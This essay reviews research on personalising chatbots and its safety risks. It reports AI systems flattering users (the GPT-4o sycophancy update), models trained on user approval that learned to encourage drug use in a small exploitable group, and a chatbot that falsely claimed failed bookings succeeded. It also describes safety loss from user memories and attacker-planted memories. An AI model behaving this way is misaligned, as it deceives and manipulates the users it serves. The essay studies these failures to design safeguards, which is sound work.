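Suppose a chatbot answers questions about medicines. The raters put a weight of 1 on the length of an answer and a weight of 1 on a warning against drinking alcohol with the medicine. One user wants shorter answers, so their scores imply a weight of −1 on length. Another user finds the warnings annoying, so their scores imply a weight of −1 on the warning. Both weights differ from the raters' by 2, so if the scores are equally informative, the algorithm learns both at the same speed. The data don't indicate that shortening answers is harmless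 while dropping the warning is dangerous.

Agnihotri and colleagues' λ doesn't help here because it can account for the raters' mistakes but not the user's. θ is defined as whatever the user rewards, so if the second user scores answers higher without the warning, leaving it out reduces regret.

Always siding with the raters when they disagree with the user would be no better. The raters may prefer long answers because most people do, and they may all overrate answers that sound confident. The builder has to decide which judgments a user can change, using information that the scores don't contain.

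### The case for following the user

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that averaging raters' preferences serves people with minority preferences badly. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on the average becomes direct, which doesn't suit the 40%. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style is badly served on all three.

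*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. One of its eight simulated users agreed with the majority on only 33% of comparisons. A separate reward model for this user captured the user's preferences, but a pooled model did not. A method that combined personal and shared learning captured them only partly, although it had the best average accuracy.

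Gârbacea also answers six objections to personalisation. One is that current models already satisfy hundreds of millions of people. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have nothing to compare these models with, and that averages hide the people whom the models serve badly. The point about minorities is fair, but Kirk and colleagues did let people compare, and individual tuning added little to pooled tuning on average. Gârbacea considers the computation and data needed for each user manageable, because small adapters and learning from a few examples reduce both. Some critics would improve general capabilities first, but Gârbacea replies that a model that ignores a user's level of expertise fails that user however well it does on benchmarks. Others object that preferences are too unstable to learn. Gârbacea answers that some, such as communication style, are fairly stable, and that a system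 should model the others as dependent on context.

The remaining two objections concern safety. If everyone's model behaves differently, auditors can't hold it to a common standard, and a model that knows a person's weaknesses can exploit them. Gârbacea answers the first with "bounded personalization", in which style adapts to the user while accuracy and safety rules stay the same for everyone. The answer to the second is that aggregation also manipulates people, by pushing them towards the majority's norms. That shows that refusing to personalise has drawbacks, but it doesn't show that safeguards can prevent manipulation.

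Gârbacea would let users freely change tone, format, length and technical level. Sensitive or value-laden topics would need extra safeguards, and users would have no control over factual accuracy, safety-critical information or the protection of third parties. The principle is that users may decide what mainly affects themselves. This works well for a threatening letter to a neighbour, because the letter affects the neighbour but only the user rates it. The principle gives less guidance about advice that endangers only the user. Gârbacea also puts content that could harm users outside their control, but doesn't fully explain where their autonomy ends.

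Flattery doesn't fit neatly into this division either, because it can affect accuracy as well as tone. A model that praises a bad business plan gives the user an inaccurate assessment of it.

### When approval rewards flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout.

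The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that a candid answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 60% of the weight and users' ratings have 40%, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.72. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70.

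Before the release, most offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model, trusting the positive results.

The sycophancy in GPT‑4o came mainly from feedback that OpenAI had combined across users, so it doesn't show what happens when a model adapts to one person. OpenAI reported that a user's stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and listed more personalisation among the remedies, because one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. The features OpenAI described let users choose a personality or give instructions, which is safer than inferring from a thumbs-up that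 someone wants more praise.

An earlier experiment shows that a single model can flatter selectively. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated users' approval. In therapy-like conversations, some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when these users were only 2% of the population, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

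Suppose encouragement gains 1 point with 2% of users and loses 1 point with the rest. Encouraging everyone would lose 0.96 points on average, so training discourages it. But if the model can tell the users apart, it can encourage only the 2% and gain 0.02 points on average, which training rewards. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the individual rater who will judge its answer.

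Williams and colleagues still trained one model on everybody's feedback. They expect separate adapters for each user to make the problem worse, but they did not test this. They simulated all the users and designed the situations so that harmful answers could earn approval. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn this strategy in training, but it doesn't measure how often real users would reward it.

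*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 992 people to discuss relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot used a summary of earlier sessions, a profile from a survey, or no personal information. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had. But personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information.

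These results are somewhat reassuring about personal information alone, but the chatbot did not learn from users' approval. Akbulut and colleagues also instructed every version not to intensify the emotional tone, because the model had sometimes done so in a pilot. A product without such instructions might have stronger effects.

### Safety lost as a side effect

Adapting a model to one user's feedback can weaken its safety even if the user never rewards anything harmful. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model that had been trained for safety and reasoning, separately on each user's choices, and tested the results on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known better answers. On two of three datasets, the fine-tuned models predicted users' choices better but became worse at recognising safe and well-reasoned answers, with declines of up to 20%. On the third dataset, Reddit summaries,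 where people disagreed less, neither kind of accuracy changed much.

In one of the two affected datasets, the simulated users differed only in the expertise, amount of information and style they wanted. The model apparently lost some of its earlier training while learning these harmless preferences. But Dong and colleagues measured how reward models scored existing answers, not what a generator would write. The datasets also averaged roughly 9,000 to 42,000 comparisons per user, so 20 choices from a real person would probably cause less damage.

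Personal information can make a model less safe even when its weights stay fixed. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots truthful, harmless memories from users' earlier conversations, then sent them harmful requests. GPT-4o complied with 14.5% of the requests without memories and 25% to 29% with them, depending on the memory system. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the share rose from 9% to between 21% and 31%. GPT-4o-mini changed least, from 23% to between 27% and 30%.

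The memories seem to supply an innocent explanation for a harmful request. In one case, a model with a memory that the user liked hiking interpreted a dangerous request as a question about campfires. Guo and colleagues added conversations on particular themes, such as money worries, and found that compliance rose mainly for harmful requests related to the added theme. The problem lessened when an extra step had the model check whether it was excusing a request because of personal context.

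### Separating taste from constraints

The most direct safeguard is to give the model a shared reward that no user can change and a personal reward based only on permitted features:

r(x, a) = r_shared(x, a) + ⟨φ_style(x, a), θ⟩

Adding the two rewards isn't enough, because a strong personal preference can outweigh a shared judgment. Suppose the shared reward for the warning about alcohol is 1 point, and this user's dislike of length subtracts 0.02 points per word. Including a 60-word warning then lowers the total reward by 0.2 points, so the system leaves it out, even though the user never objected to the warning and θ contains only a weight on length.

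A fixed constraint avoids this trade-off. The system first discards every answer that lacks a necessary warning, then uses θ to choose among the rest, so the user may get a 15-word warning instead of a 60-word one. *CAPTURE* (2026), which deals with corrupted memories in personalised assistants, argues that such constraints should be kept where users can't revise them, because fine-tuning and adversarial prompts can break safety training.

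If the builder obtains the shared reward by fitting one part of the model to all the raters, as Eldagla and colleagues did, it will contain the majority's taste as well as its judgments about safety. With separate labels for accuracy and harm, the builder could prevent one user's feedback from removing the warning but still let it change the length the raters preferred.

A constraint works only as well as the system that checks it. Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a booking task, ordinary training had taught the chatbot to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. Mixing general safety examples into the training data was even less reliable. In therapy conversations, it barely reduced harmful behaviour, even though it improved the model's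 scores on safety benchmarks.

A strict filter can also impose the majority's taste. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) adjusts a language model to each person's sensitivity to toxic language, within broader safety limits. Allowing too much personalization could help someone generate abuse, but allowing too little could suppress dialect, reclaimed words or replies to hate speech.

A cap on how far the model may move from the reference model limits the harm from errors that the filter misses and the builder did not foresee. If personal rewards can differ by at most 1 and τ = 0.5, adaptation can multiply an output's probability by at most e², or about 7.4. A harmful answer that the reference model gives once in 10,000 times would then appear at most about 7 times in 10,000. But if the reference model already flatters the user in 5% of its answers, adaptation could raise that share to 28%. The cap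 also limits adaptation to harmless tastes, such as the user's preference for woodcuts, so it works best alongside constraints that distinguish harmless tastes from dangerous advice.

### Testing the adapted model and letting users correct it

Safety tests on the reference model are weak evidence about the model after adaptation, so the builder has to repeat them with the user's preferences and memories in place. As with accuracy, the average result can look good even when some users fare badly. When Williams and colleagues trained a model on feedback from a group of users in which 2% were exploitable, standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

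No one can test a million adapters by hand, but a short preference vector makes testing easier. If users differ in six weights, the builder can test all 64 combinations of very low and very high values before anyone uses the system. The builder should test each combination on harmful requests related to that type of user's interests, where Guo and colleagues found the largest effect, and on questions to which the pleasing answer is wrong. These tests can still miss a problem that arises only with intermediate weights or particular memories.

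Gârbacea recommends letting users view, correct, delete and reset what a system has learned about them. This is especially useful when the system has misunderstood someone. According to *Beyond a Global Norm*, for example, a profile of sensitivity to toxic language may partly reflect what the person happened to see or the biases of the classifier. These controls don't protect a neighbour from a harmful letter the user wants to send, however, and a user who enjoys flattery has little reason to switch it off. Students may likewise prefer a tutor that teaches them less, so a developer who wants to help them learn can't rely only on which tutors they prefer.

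### The right preference in the wrong place

A harmless and accurately learned preference can still spoil an answer if the assistant applies it in the wrong context. Someone may like jokes and emojis in chats with an assistant but not in a letter it writes to their bank. Researchers call this over-personalisation.

Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, found that models can often identify which stored preferences are inappropriate but still use them in their answers. When asked only to decide which preferences applied, Gemma-4-31B correctly rejected 99% of the inappropriate ones in one benchmark, but when it wrote the answer, the same preferences appeared so strongly that an automatic judge scored the leakage at 9.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

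To find the cause, Jang and colleagues measured how strongly a model favoured "apply" over "suppress" for each preference. Telling the model that it would also have to write an answer moved these scores towards "apply", but hardly affected its ability to rank suitable preferences above unsuitable ones. The researchers could therefore correct much of the error by subtracting a constant, estimated from labelled examples, from the scores. With this correction, one small model went from rejecting 15% of unsuitable preferences to rejecting 71%.

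It can be simpler to make the decision in a separate call and then give the result to the model as it writes. With this method, Gemma's leakage score fell to 1.1, while its use of suitable preferences stayed about the same. The improvement was smaller on the other two datasets, where the four models' leakage scores fell from 6.2–8.9 to 4.5–6.2. A builder should therefore also check the finished answer, particularly when the user will send it to somebody else.

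### When the user's taste has changed

Old feedback can make a system slow to adjust when a user's taste changes. Suppose a user has given 100 scores that favor woodcuts and then loses interest in them. If the system gives every score equal weight, it takes another 100 scores to move the estimate halfway to the new taste. If it multiplies the weight of all earlier scores by 0.95 after each new one, it takes only 14.

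Forgetting makes the estimate noisier for users whose taste hasn't changed. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate's standard deviation is about 0.08 with forgetting and 0.05 with 100 equally weighted scores. Kirk and colleagues' participants mostly kept the same wishes, so a system should probably forget some preferences much more slowly than others.

A chatbot can also ask the user what they prefer. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) had people choose between replies in 500 conversations. The user's preference was clear in some conversations, while in others later remarks had made it uncertain or replaced it. The table shows how often people chose each type of reply.

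| What the chatbot does | Preference clear | Preference uncertain | Preference replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the old preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offers options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Changes its behaviour | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, mostly kept acting on the old preference. Their own replies used a suitable approach 83% of the time when the preference was clear, but only 37% when it was uncertain and 48% when the user had replaced it. When the models picked from four ready-made replies, two of them suitable, they succeeded 82% to 90% of the time. As with over-personalisation, they recognised good responses more often than they produced them.

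Better prompts did not reliably fix this. Several made the models generally more likely to hedge, even when the preference was clear. Training helped more. Across four open models, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of suitable replies from 48.0% to 55.5%, and adding a reward that tied the model's internal choice of approach to the human choices in the table raised it to 65.5%. It is uncertain how much this training would help people using their own assistants, because language models wrote the benchmark's conversations and the people in the study judged other users' preferences.

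An apparent change of taste may also come from text that an attacker put in the assistant's memory. Recording the source of each memory helps when the text came from an untrusted web page or email. In *CAPTURE*'s experiments, source records alone worked better than the paper's own method in such cases, but not when the user and the attacker wrote the same kind of sentence. Before acting on a surprising new preference with serious consequences, the assistant should confirm it with the user through a channel that an attacker can't write to.
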